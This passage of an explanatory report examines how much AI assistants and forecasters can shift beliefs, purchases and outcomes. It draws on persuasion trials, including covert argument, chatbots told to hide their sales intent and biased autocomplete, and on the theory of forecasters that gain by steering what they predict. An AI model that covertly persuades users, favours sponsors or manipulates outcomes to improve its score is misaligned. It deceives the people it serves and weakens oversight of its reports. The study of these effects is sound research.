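Participants were poor at noticing errors, and their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false. In September 2026, about ten months after most participants' conversations, the researchers contacted people from the policy experiments again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect is small, but it came from conversations with a median length of 14 minutes.

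### Influence without open argument

An assistant can also change beliefs while helping with something else. In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, people wrote about social issues, such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, with an AI tool that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had biased its suggestions towards one side. Across two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* (2026).

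Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports an opinion shift of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is equivalent to about 12 points on a 100-point scale, which would match the best persuasive chatbots. Part of the shift might come from people wanting to be consistent with what they had just written, but attitudes moved even among those who did not accept the suggested text. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not meaningfully reduce the effect, so relying on disclosure to protect people from this kind of influence is risky. The survey came straight after the writing task, so it does not show how long the change lasts.

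*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of changing a model's personality rather than its arguments. The month-long project with the UK AI Security Institute involved 3,534 British adults. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to make five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, whose behaviour ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, the other 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

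After four weeks, users of the warmer versions scored 4.9 points higher than users of the colder ones on a 100-point measure of belief that AI really is conscious, and 11 points higher on whether AI seems conscious. The researchers did not instruct any version to argue that AI is conscious, though the warmer ones expressed emotions and described experiences of their own. In the single-conversation trial, the difference in belief was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that repeated use matters, but the evidence is weaker than it is for warmth because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

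The warmer versions also increased people's attachment to the assistant and their wish for future AI companionship, with no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health. Attachment was highest at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at about 0.3 on that scale.

This trial comes closer to measuring performative power than the political trials do, because it compares personalities that an operator could plausibly deploy to everyone. Halving the 4.9-point gap gives a lower bound on P of about 0.025 for the belief that AI is conscious, whichever personality the operator currently uses. The bound applies to people who use the assistant every weekday for a month.

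### What ordinary conversations show

Records of real use avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but they lack random assignment. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who had requested them under European data protection law and donated them for research. The histories contained about 825,000 turns, each made up of a user's message and a reply. The study used GPT-4o to label who was steering the conversation. A reply counted as an attempt to steer if ChatGPT ended it with a follow-up question or a request for more information, and the attempt counted as a success if the user accepted the suggestion or supplied the information.

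By this coding, the assistant successfully steered the user in 18.3% of turns, tried and failed in 24.6%, and made no attempt in 57.1%, so about 43% of attempts succeeded. The share of conversations with at least one success rose from about 11% before GPT-4o's release in May 2024 to almost 50% afterwards.

These figures show who proposed the next step, but not whether the proposal caused it. If ChatGPT offers to turn some notes into an email and the user agrees, that counts as a success even if the user was about to ask for it. If ChatGPT asks for the user's budget before recommending a laptop, the user's reply also counts as a success, although the question mainly helps the user get a better answer. The 57.1% without an attempt could include responses that pushed the user hard towards one opinion but did not end with a question. The share of successful steering is therefore neither an upper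 nor a lower bound on P.

The labels are also imperfect, matching the human annotators' decisions 75% of the time in a validation sample of 262 turns. Karnam and colleagues present their results as signs of a trend, not precise estimates for the population. The rise after May 2024 could partly reflect changes in what people used ChatGPT for, since they also turned to it more for companionship and health advice. An A/B test would isolate the effect of the suggestions by removing them for some users.

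### From a laboratory effect to a population effect

A trial in which everyone discusses an election measures the average effect among people who discuss it. Most users of an assistant may never raise the subject, and those who do may forget the answer or hear the other side before they vote. A rough estimate of the effect on all users is

population effect = (L − B) × s × k × m

L is the laboratory effect, and B is the shift the same people would have had from whatever they would have read instead. For performative power, B is the effect of the assistant's current answers. The share of users who raise the subject is s, the share of the effect that lasts until the decision is k, and the share that remains after opposing messages is m.

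Suppose an assistant has ten million users in a country, and a month before an election its operator makes it favour one candidate whenever someone asks about the vote. Take L as 5 points, the pro-Carney model's effect on voting intentions. Assume that the current answers would have moved people one point in the same direction, so B is 1, and that 20% of users ask about the election. A third of the effect survives the month, as in the trials with voters, and opposing messages cancel a quarter of what is left. The population effect is then

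4 × 0.20 × 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.2 points

or 20,000 extra votes for the candidate. If all of them would otherwise have gone to the main rival, the margin between the two changes by 40,000.

Only L and k in this example come from experiments, and the result is very sensitive to the other values. If 60% of users asked about the election just before voting, leaving almost no time for the effect to fade, it would be 1.8 points. If 5% asked a month ahead and opposing messages cancelled half the effect, it would be 0.03 points, or about 3,300 votes. The formula also assumes that the people who ask are as persuadable as those in the trial. They might be more persuadable if they ask because they are undecided, or less persuadable if they only want the address of a polling station.

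### The eight-week field experiment

The best direct evidence on this step comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks to get used to the assistant, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It argued at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that argued openly against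 their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also counted how many people would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month. The covert argument changed that share by 1 point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

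The 21 points seem far larger than the effects in the British trials mostly because they measure a different outcome. On the five-point attitude scale, the open conversation moved people by 0.49, or about 12 points out of 100. That is close to the 12.9 points Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2026, so the participants in the field experiment were not unusually hard to persuade.

One reason for the small covert effect is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to the covert version had seen universal basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. But low exposure explains only part of the gap between the covert version and the open conversation. If the covert version affected only the people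 who saw a mention, its average effect on them was 0.034/0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. Some of the remaining gap is presumably because the effect faded, since many mentions came weeks before the final survey. The rest is probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument.

Multiplying the open conversation's effect by the 60% exposure would have predicted 0.22 standard deviations, more than six times what the experiment found. So L in the worked example has to come from conversations like the ones people will have. If the operator there only slipped in an occasional favourable remark, even 0.2 points would probably be too high.

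### How far the effects shrink

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a company cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. A company whose assistant raises politics uninvited also risks being caught. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and people soon noticed. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this argument. They observe that exposure to online content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each item, and that it is hard to get people into 14-minute political conversations without paying them. In the field experiment, weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the covert effect grew with repetition.

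The argument's main weakness is that it depends on the subject. Few people ask an assistant about universal basic income, but health made up about 10% of the conversations that Karnam and colleagues collected, and finance another 9%. When a user asks whether to fix a mortgage rate, the assistant's whole reply is about that decision, so the operator doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up.

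A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues resembles this situation more closely. In the weeks before the main trial, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which either took a favourable view or weighed the good and bad points. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, five times the covert effect on universal basic income. Three weeks later, a difference of 0.101 standard deviations remained. Participants were still told what to discuss, but the experiment compared two versions of an assistant they already used.

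For political opinions, the field experiment deserves more weight than the survey trials because it let people choose their own subjects. But it covered only one policy over eight weeks, and its confidence interval includes a shift in votes that could decide a close election. There is less reason to expect the laboratory effects to shrink as much in ordinary use on subjects that users raise themselves. The same is true of the beliefs about AI consciousness in the relationship trial, because users encounter an assistant's personality whatever subject they choose.

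## How much do assistants change what people buy and do?

Shopping is one of the subjects users bring up themselves, and trials of shopping assistants have found larger effects than the political trials. The size of the effect depends on which outcome researchers measure. An assistant may change what people say they would buy, or which link they click, without changing what they buy. People may also buy something and later regret it.

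### Steering people towards a product

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) report an early experiment, run in January 2024, in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. In it, 528 people in the UK talked to a GPT-4 shopping assistant for up to ten minutes and then made a hypothetical choice between two novels by Haruki Murakami. The researchers instructed the assistant, in its system prompt, to favour one novel subtly and not to lie. The two versions of the assistant differed only in which novel they favoured.

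Werner and colleagues estimate that 36% of participants would have switched novels if the assistant had favoured the other one. This is a net difference between the two groups, so the true share could be higher. Halving the 36%, as with the rival political chatbots, gives a P of at least 0.18 for this choice. About 39% of participants did not notice the steering, although the researchers had told everyone in the instructions that the assistant worked for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Those who did notice were still more likely to choose the favoured novel. But the researchers had picked two similar books so that few people would have a strong preference, which made the choice easy to sway.

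*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports a more realistic test from early 2026. 2,012 regular e-book readers browsed a catalogue of 5,495 titles and picked one they expected to receive. The researchers made a random fifth of the products "sponsored". People chose a sponsored book 26.8% of the time when a chatbot only listed those books first, and 61.2% of the time when its system prompt told it to persuade people to choose them. For an operator whose assistant currently only reorders its lists, P is therefore at least 0.34 in this task. Results did not differ significantly between the five models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

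The chatbots attached caveats to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Conversations with the most one-sided caveats were the most likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored book, although nobody randomised the tactics. The chatbots rarely made things up, so checking their claims for accuracy would miss most of the steering.

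Warning people in advance and labelling the sponsored books lowered the share who chose one from 61.2% to 55.5%. The drop is not statistically significant, but with about 400 people in each group, a true reduction of as much as 12 points is still plausible. Labels may help a little, but most of the effect remained. In another group, the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent. The share choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, and 14.6% of people noticed any bias, compared with 22.3% for the chatbot that persuaded openly. An operator worried about being caught would lose some influence by hiding the chatbot's intent, but would still gain about 14 points over listing the sponsored books first.

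The researchers also asked participants whether they would rather keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people. It also suggests that little was at stake, since most people in every group gave up their book for a dollar when the average catalogue price was $7.40. If people kept sponsored and other books at the same rate, about 35%, the 34-point shift in choices becomes a shift of only about 12 points in the share of people who chose a sponsored book and would have kept it.

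Participants then learned which books had been sponsored and could change their minds. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot only listed sponsored books first, and 1.2 points in the group with an ordinary search page. This is the trial's closest measure of regret, but it is weak because the researchers had just told participants the study was about manipulation. Returns, refunds or reviews a few weeks later would be better evidence.

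Most models seem to follow an operator's commercial instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that in earlier tests by Wu and colleagues, a majority of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when gently nudged to do so. In a follow-up with twelve models, a user could defeat the sponsored recommendations with a short request for a table, though this only protects users who think to ask for one.

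### Steering through questions

An assistant can also influence a choice through the questions it asks. In an article for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio describes his research on this with colleagues from Stanford and Reddit. When an assistant asks about cuisine, formality or budget before recommending a restaurant, its questions determine which options the user sees and in what order. The user still makes the final choice, but from a narrower list.

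Suppose someone wants a cheap fish restaurant nearby, but the only fish restaurants are a cheap one across town and an expensive one around the corner. If the assistant asks only about cuisine and budget, it will recommend the cheap one. If it asks only about cuisine and location, it will recommend the expensive one. Both recommendations follow from the user's answers, and a reader would find nothing false in either conversation. An operator that earned a commission from the expensive restaurant could steer the user there by leaving out the question about budget.

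Banchio argues that this power is limited because the assistant has no information about the user's preferences in advance. A fixed script will work on some users and fail with others, just as a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish will lose some customers. The research therefore supports varying the questions and recommendations at random. Banchio is also cautious about full algorithmic transparency, because a completely predictable assistant would adapt poorly to its users.

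His article gives no estimate of how far questions can shift choices. An investigator could measure this effect by randomising which questions the assistant asks first, while keeping the list of restaurants and the ranking rule the same. If the operator already varies the assistant's questions at random, the investigator would need many conversations with each version, because one transcript would be weak evidence of the average effect.

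### Answers above search results

The experiment that hid Google's AI Overviews showed that the overviews reduce clicks to outside websites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* found that people clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with an overview. Most users therefore see only the facts from those sources that the overview includes.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 people to see a summary of either the benefits or the harms of a topic, at the top or in the middle of a results page, and compared them with a control group. The summaries shifted people's attitudes. Between 72% and 78% of each group said they had noticed and read the summary. Unlike the experiment that hid the overviews, this one compares two answers an operator might give.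 But it measured only attitudes, and people who come to think better of a treatment or technology may not act on that opinion.

Summaries can also change which sources people read. In a field experiment described in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), *The Washington Post* randomly showed some readers an AI answer above its site's search results in October and November 2024. Each answer cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. Among 37,561 readers, those shown AI answers spread their collective attention more widely and had more information in common. The two groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

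All the articles came from one publisher, so that experiment can't show how AI answers affect competition between websites. On the wider web, small sites seem to lose a larger share of their traffic than large ones. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which visits to generally small websites fell by 41.8% after people adopted language models, while traffic to the 500 largest sites did not decline significantly. The people in that study chose when to start using a language model, so other changes in their habits could explain part of the fall.

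### What ChatGPT outages reveal about investors

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* and found that stock trading volume fell significantly during outages. The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, when investors would have most use for a quick summary. It was also larger for companies with more short-term institutional investors. Trades moved prices less during outages, and returns varied less, which suggests that fewer investors were trading on new information.

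Trading volume counts purchases and sales together, so it does not show whether ChatGPT led investors to buy or to sell. Research described in WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) examined the direction of trades. Small investors' trades began to match the sentiment an AI model found in the same information after ChatGPT's release. The match faded during ChatGPT outages, which makes it less likely that the release merely coincided with some other change in how people traded.

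An outage identifies the effect of having the service. Let Y(current) be the share of investors who buy a stock while ChatGPT gives its present answers, Y(off) the share who buy during an outage, and Y(f) the share who would buy if OpenAI deployed another version, f. The two effects are

outage effect = Y(current) − Y(off)

effect of changing the answers = Y(f) − Y(current)

We can't work out the effect of changing an assistant's answers from the effect of an outage, or the reverse. Suppose 40 of 100 investors buy a stock whether or not ChatGPT is working, but 60 would buy if it gave more optimistic answers. The outage effect is zero, and the effect of changing the answers is 20 points. Now suppose ChatGPT's summary of an earnings report leads 30 more of the 100 investors to buy that day, and any accurate summary would have done the same. The outage effect is 30 points, but an operator choosing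 among accurate summaries would have almost no power over these purchases.

Outages are also brief, and investors can switch to another assistant or wait. The estimates therefore measure the effect of briefly losing ChatGPT, and could understate how much people depend on AI in general. They also assume that outages don't coincide with anything else that affects trading. Using many outages reduces this risk, and Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* uses 21 full outages that overlapped with American trading hours in 2023 and 2024.

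Professor Wu, one of the researchers on a related study, argues in a CUHK Business School article about it that generative AI mostly repeats existing market sentiment and has no independent influence on trading. But Wu accepts that people who trust its answers may act on them and together push up a price. An assistant that only repeats what others think can still spread a view to people who would not otherwise have acted on it.

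### When an agent does the buying

An AI agent can choose a product and buy it for the user. OpenAI announced a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT in September 2025. Ordinary advice influences a decision that the user still has to make and carry out, but a purchasing agent's choice takes effect unless the user intervenes. The main unknown is therefore how often users intervene.

Suppose a new version of an agent would pick a different product in a share c of purchases, and users reject a share r of those changed picks and buy what the old version would have chosen. The share of purchases that change is

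c × (1 − r)

If the update changes 30% of picks and users reverse 10% of those, 27% of purchases change. The overall approval rate is not enough to estimate r. Users may approve 95% of purchases because the agent chooses well, or because they approve whatever it suggests. An operator could find out which by occasionally having the agent propose its second choice. If users reject 5% of first choices and 6% of second choices, their approval does little to limit the operator's power. Users will probably check a washing machine more carefully than toothpaste, so r should vary with the price and importance of the purchase.

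In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured what influences AI agents' own choices when they shop. They built a mock online shop with eight products in two rows of four, and asked agents running on three models to buy one. They randomised the products' positions and tags, and varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. No human could overrule the agents, so the results are evidence about c but not about r.

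Allouah and colleagues estimated each feature's influence with a conditional logit model, in which a feature with coefficient β multiplies the odds of choosing a product by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge, which marks a product the shop recommends, has a β of 1.06, so it multiplies the odds by about 2.9. The table shows how likely each agent would be to choose a product it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

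| Change to the product's listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position also had a large effect, as it does for people using search engines. All three agents favoured the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce this effect.

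These results show that more than one company can steer what an agent buys. The shop can influence another company's agent by awarding a badge or rearranging the page, and a seller can do so by rewriting a product description. The agent's developer can shift purchases by updating the model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and market shares changed substantially. There is no sign that Google intended this. All three models date from 2025, and newer agents may have different biases. The Gemini update suggests that an operator would need to measure these biases again for each release.

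Simulated customers would make such measurements cheaper, but they are a doubtful substitute for people. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), language models played customers using Amazon's shopping assistant, and an agent and a human selected exactly the same product in only 1.3% of cases. Two humans might also rarely choose the same product from such a large catalogue, so the figure may exaggerate the problem. Even so, simulated customers give little evidence of how often real ones would reject an agent's choice.

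### Advertising inside assistants

Advertising gives operators a commercial reason to steer people's choices. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to US users on its free and cheapest paid tiers. By the end of August, the advertisements were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, gives totals of more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries, while The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of countries at 83. In tests by the search-marketing firm SE Ranking, advertisements appeared on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*).

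OpenAI labels the advertisements, places them below ChatGPT's answers, and says that they do not influence those answers. An action set limited to what OpenAI's published rules permit therefore excludes a chatbot that promotes sponsored products in its answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) records that Anthropic has gone further and promised to keep advertisements and paid product placements out of Claude.

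So far, advertisements outside the answer seem to be worth little. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, describes a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze that used data from 1,898 online shops. In American traffic, a visit from a ChatGPT advertisement brought in $0.89 of revenue, compared with $2.45 from a Google search advertisement. Kaiser and Schulze calculate that a ChatGPT click is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser who wants the same return as on Google, but the largest advertiser whose costs are public paid $1.72 per click. The figure in the title of Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026) matches the ratio of those two prices, so it may not hold for advertisers who pay less.

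Revenue per visit measures purchases, but it does not show how many of them an advertisement caused. Some people who clicked an advertisement, whether on Google or ChatGPT, would have bought the product anyway.

The low returns put pressure on the rule that keeps advertising out of the answers. Kaiser and Schulze estimate that advertising earns OpenAI about $1 a year per free user, while generating the answers costs about $5. OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply advertising revenue of about $40 per free user. Rijo observes that the obvious way to make advertisements more valuable is to put them inside the answers, at the risk of losing users' trust. The e-book experiment suggests why this is tempting, since persuasion in the conversation more than doubled the share of people choosing a sponsored product. OpenAI has said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with ChatGPT's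 users, but has also repeated its commitment to keep advertising from influencing the answers.

Outsiders could test whether OpenAI keeps to that commitment by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions with and without advertising and checking whether the answers favour advertisers. This comparison is possible because advertisements reached different countries at different times and the more expensive tiers have none. Kaiser and Schulze used the staggered launch to study traffic, and estimated that ChatGPT's unpaid referrals to shops fell by 6% to 8% when advertisements arrived. The visitors who still came bought at the same rate as before. People may have clicked on advertisements instead of ordinary links, used ChatGPT less for shopping, or received answers with fewer links. Only the last would be a change in the answers, and referral counts cannot distinguish it from the others.

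## When does a forecaster gain by changing what it forecasts?

An operator can have a reason to steer people even when no advertiser is paying. If it is rewarded only for predicting people accurately, it can increase its reward by learning about them or by steering them. A music app can better predict a listener's requests by learning that she likes both jazz and opera, or by playing so much jazz that she stops asking for opera.

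### How much steering can add

Hardt and colleagues separate the two by splitting a model's average loss (its average prediction error) after deployment into two parts:

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

Here φ is the model that produced the existing data and θ is a possible replacement. R(φ, θ) is the average loss θ would have on the data people produce while φ is in use. R(θ, θ), also called the performative risk PR(θ), is its average loss on the data they produce once θ is in use, so the equation is true by definition. Learning reduces the first term. Steering makes the bracket negative, because people react to θ in ways that make them easier for it to predict.

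An operator can learn from old data alone, but to steer people deliberately it has to know how they would react to versions it has not yet released. A/B tests are one way to get that information. The operator would also learn how to steer from the trials that would best measure its capacity to do so.

The paper's Proposition 1 limits what steering can add:

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP

θ_SL is the model that ordinary supervised learning picks from existing data, and θ_PO is the model with the lowest possible performative risk. L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. P is performative power. The 4 comes from comparing populations. Every permitted model shifts the data by at most P from where they are now, so the data under any two models differ by at most 2P. The proof makes two such comparisons, one between the training data and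 the data θ_SL would produce, and one between the training data and the data θ_PO would produce. Each adds at most 2LP. If the training data come from the version now in use, each comparison adds at most LP and the cap falls to 2LP.

The result is attractive for safety because an operator's motives matter less when its power is low. But it holds only if P covers every model the operator could choose, the training data come from a model in that set, and the loss does not jump when the data change slightly. It also caps only the average gain per user. If the loss is lost revenue, a cap of four cents per user still allows a total gain of $48 million across 1.2 billion users.

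A more serious obstacle is that the theorem requires an upper bound on P, but trials give only lower bounds. A small measured effect therefore doesn't show that the operator has little to gain.

### A bank that fails when people expect it to

Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.05 + 0.9p when the published forecast of failure is p, because depositors who read a high forecast withdraw their money. The forecaster's penalty is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The expected loss is 0.05 + 0.8p(1 − p).

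| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 25% | 27.5% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 72.5% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

Only the 50% forecast comes true, and it has the worst expected score. A forecaster that maximises its score would announce 0% or 100%. Either is wrong by five points but makes the outcome much easier to predict.

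The score also rewards accuracy whether the forecast saves the bank or ruins it, so a trivial difference can decide which happens. If the bank is slightly weaker and fails with probability 0.06 + 0.9p, announcing 0% has an expected loss of 0.06 and announcing 100% has an expected loss of 0.04. Announcing 100% now scores best, and it raises the chance of failure from 6% to 96%.

Proposition 1 gives no useful bound here. Starting from a forecast of 50%, the forecaster can move the chance of failure by up to 45 percentage points, so its power P is 0.45. L is 1 for the Brier loss, so the proposition caps the gain from steering at 1.8, although the loss itself can never exceed 1. The actual gain is 0.20. The proposition is informative only when power is small. If no forecast could move the chance of failure by more than one percentage point, the cap would be 0.04.

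### Which public forecasts can come true

Grunberg and Modigliani, in their 1954 paper on prices, distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. Simon considered elections, where a forecast can create a bandwagon for the leader or sympathy for the underdog. Both papers showed that a forecast can still be correct after it is published, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why with a graph. It plots the outcome against the forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so if it is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The forecast at that point is called a fixed point because publishing it leads to the outcome it predicts.

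More than one forecast may come true if published. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, though depositors would have a strong preference. The forecast with the best Brier score is 100%, even though the run then happens about 95% of the time.

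If the curve has a break, there may be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example in which every possible forecast is wrong. If the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise, the government does nothing and there are many.

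A forecaster cannot gain by steering events that people cannot affect. A hurricane forecast does not move the hurricane, so a score based on where it lands gives no reward for steering. The same forecast may strongly affect how many people evacuate and how many die, so a forecaster scored on how accurately it predicts the death toll could improve its record by changing its warnings. The incentive therefore depends on which outcome the score uses, even within a single forecast.

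Elections and markets have no equivalent of the landfall point, because votes and prices are themselves people's decisions. The length of the forecast period also matters. Boeken and colleagues mention a study that restricted Covid forecasts to short periods, in which new health policies would have little time to affect the numbers.

### Why better scoring doesn't solve the problem

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper, but only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, a forecast is called a fixed point if making it gives the event the same probability that it states. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the only fixed point is not the best-scoring forecast. When they draw the relationship between forecast and outcome at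 random from a broad class of smooth curves, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

This can matter even when the forecaster has little influence. Suppose each extra point in the forecast raises the bank's chance of failure by only a fifth of a point, and the fixed point is 80%. The best-scoring forecast is 90%, after which the bank fails 82% of the time. That forecast is wrong by 8 points, yet it lowers the expected loss only from 0.160 at the fixed point to 0.154. A forecaster can therefore gain only slightly from steering while substantially misstating the probability. For yes/no questions under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound implies that the error is at most half the slope of the curve, or 10 points here.

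For yes/no questions, a proper scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the stakes become so absurd that a human forecaster might win millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and only a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

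Audits may help keep forecasters from manipulating the outcomes they predict. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of expert prediction and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to do so.

Another remedy is to ask a conditional question. In the Covid example, "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision named in the condition. But only one branch happens, so only one can be scored. Suppose cases are equally likely to be high or low without distancing, and almost certain to be low with it. A forecaster can get a better score by exaggerating the danger of doing nothing, because the government then chooses distancing and nobody discovers the exaggeration. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary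 scoring rules fail in general even for conditional forecasts.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids this problem by scoring two or more predictors on how far each one beats the others. An action that makes the outcome easier for all of them to predict gives none of them an advantage, so they have no incentive to influence which action the decision-maker takes. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to steer, even where steering would otherwise have raised their scores.

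### Training a predictor without rewarding its influence

Developers can also arrange the training so that influence never earns a reward, without changing the score. The simplest method is to retrain repeatedly on the outcomes that followed the last forecast. In the first bank example, starting from a forecast of 0%, the next forecasts are 5%, 9.5% and 13.6%, and after 22 rounds the forecast is within five points of 50%. Each round improves the fit to the last round's outcomes and ignores how the new forecast will change the next ones. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, as do prediction markets in which each trader has little weight.

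*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a stricter design called the counterfactual oracle. On a small random share of questions, nobody sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic system scores it against the outcome. On all other questions, the oracle shuts down before people read the answer and receives no reward. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), the benefit is that the system can influence the world only when it has nothing to gain by doing so.

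This design makes the forecasts people read less accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and the company then earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the ones people read. The design also needs real outcomes for the hidden questions. For example, if the oracle predicts whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when nobody sees the prediction.

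Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual oracle answers the wrong question. Someone who reads a forecast wants to know what will happen in the world where they have read it. Heitzig would keep the forecast's influence, because people consult forecasts in order to act on them. He worries that when several forecasts would all come true, a capable system could choose among them to bring about outcomes it favours. He proposes instead that the system report a range fixed by a mathematical rule. Under a mild assumption, the range runs from the probability if no forecast existed to the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach. If the bank in the first example would fail 20% of the time without a forecast, the answer would be "20% to 50%". This leaves the system no choice to exploit, but a range that wide may be little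 use to a depositor.

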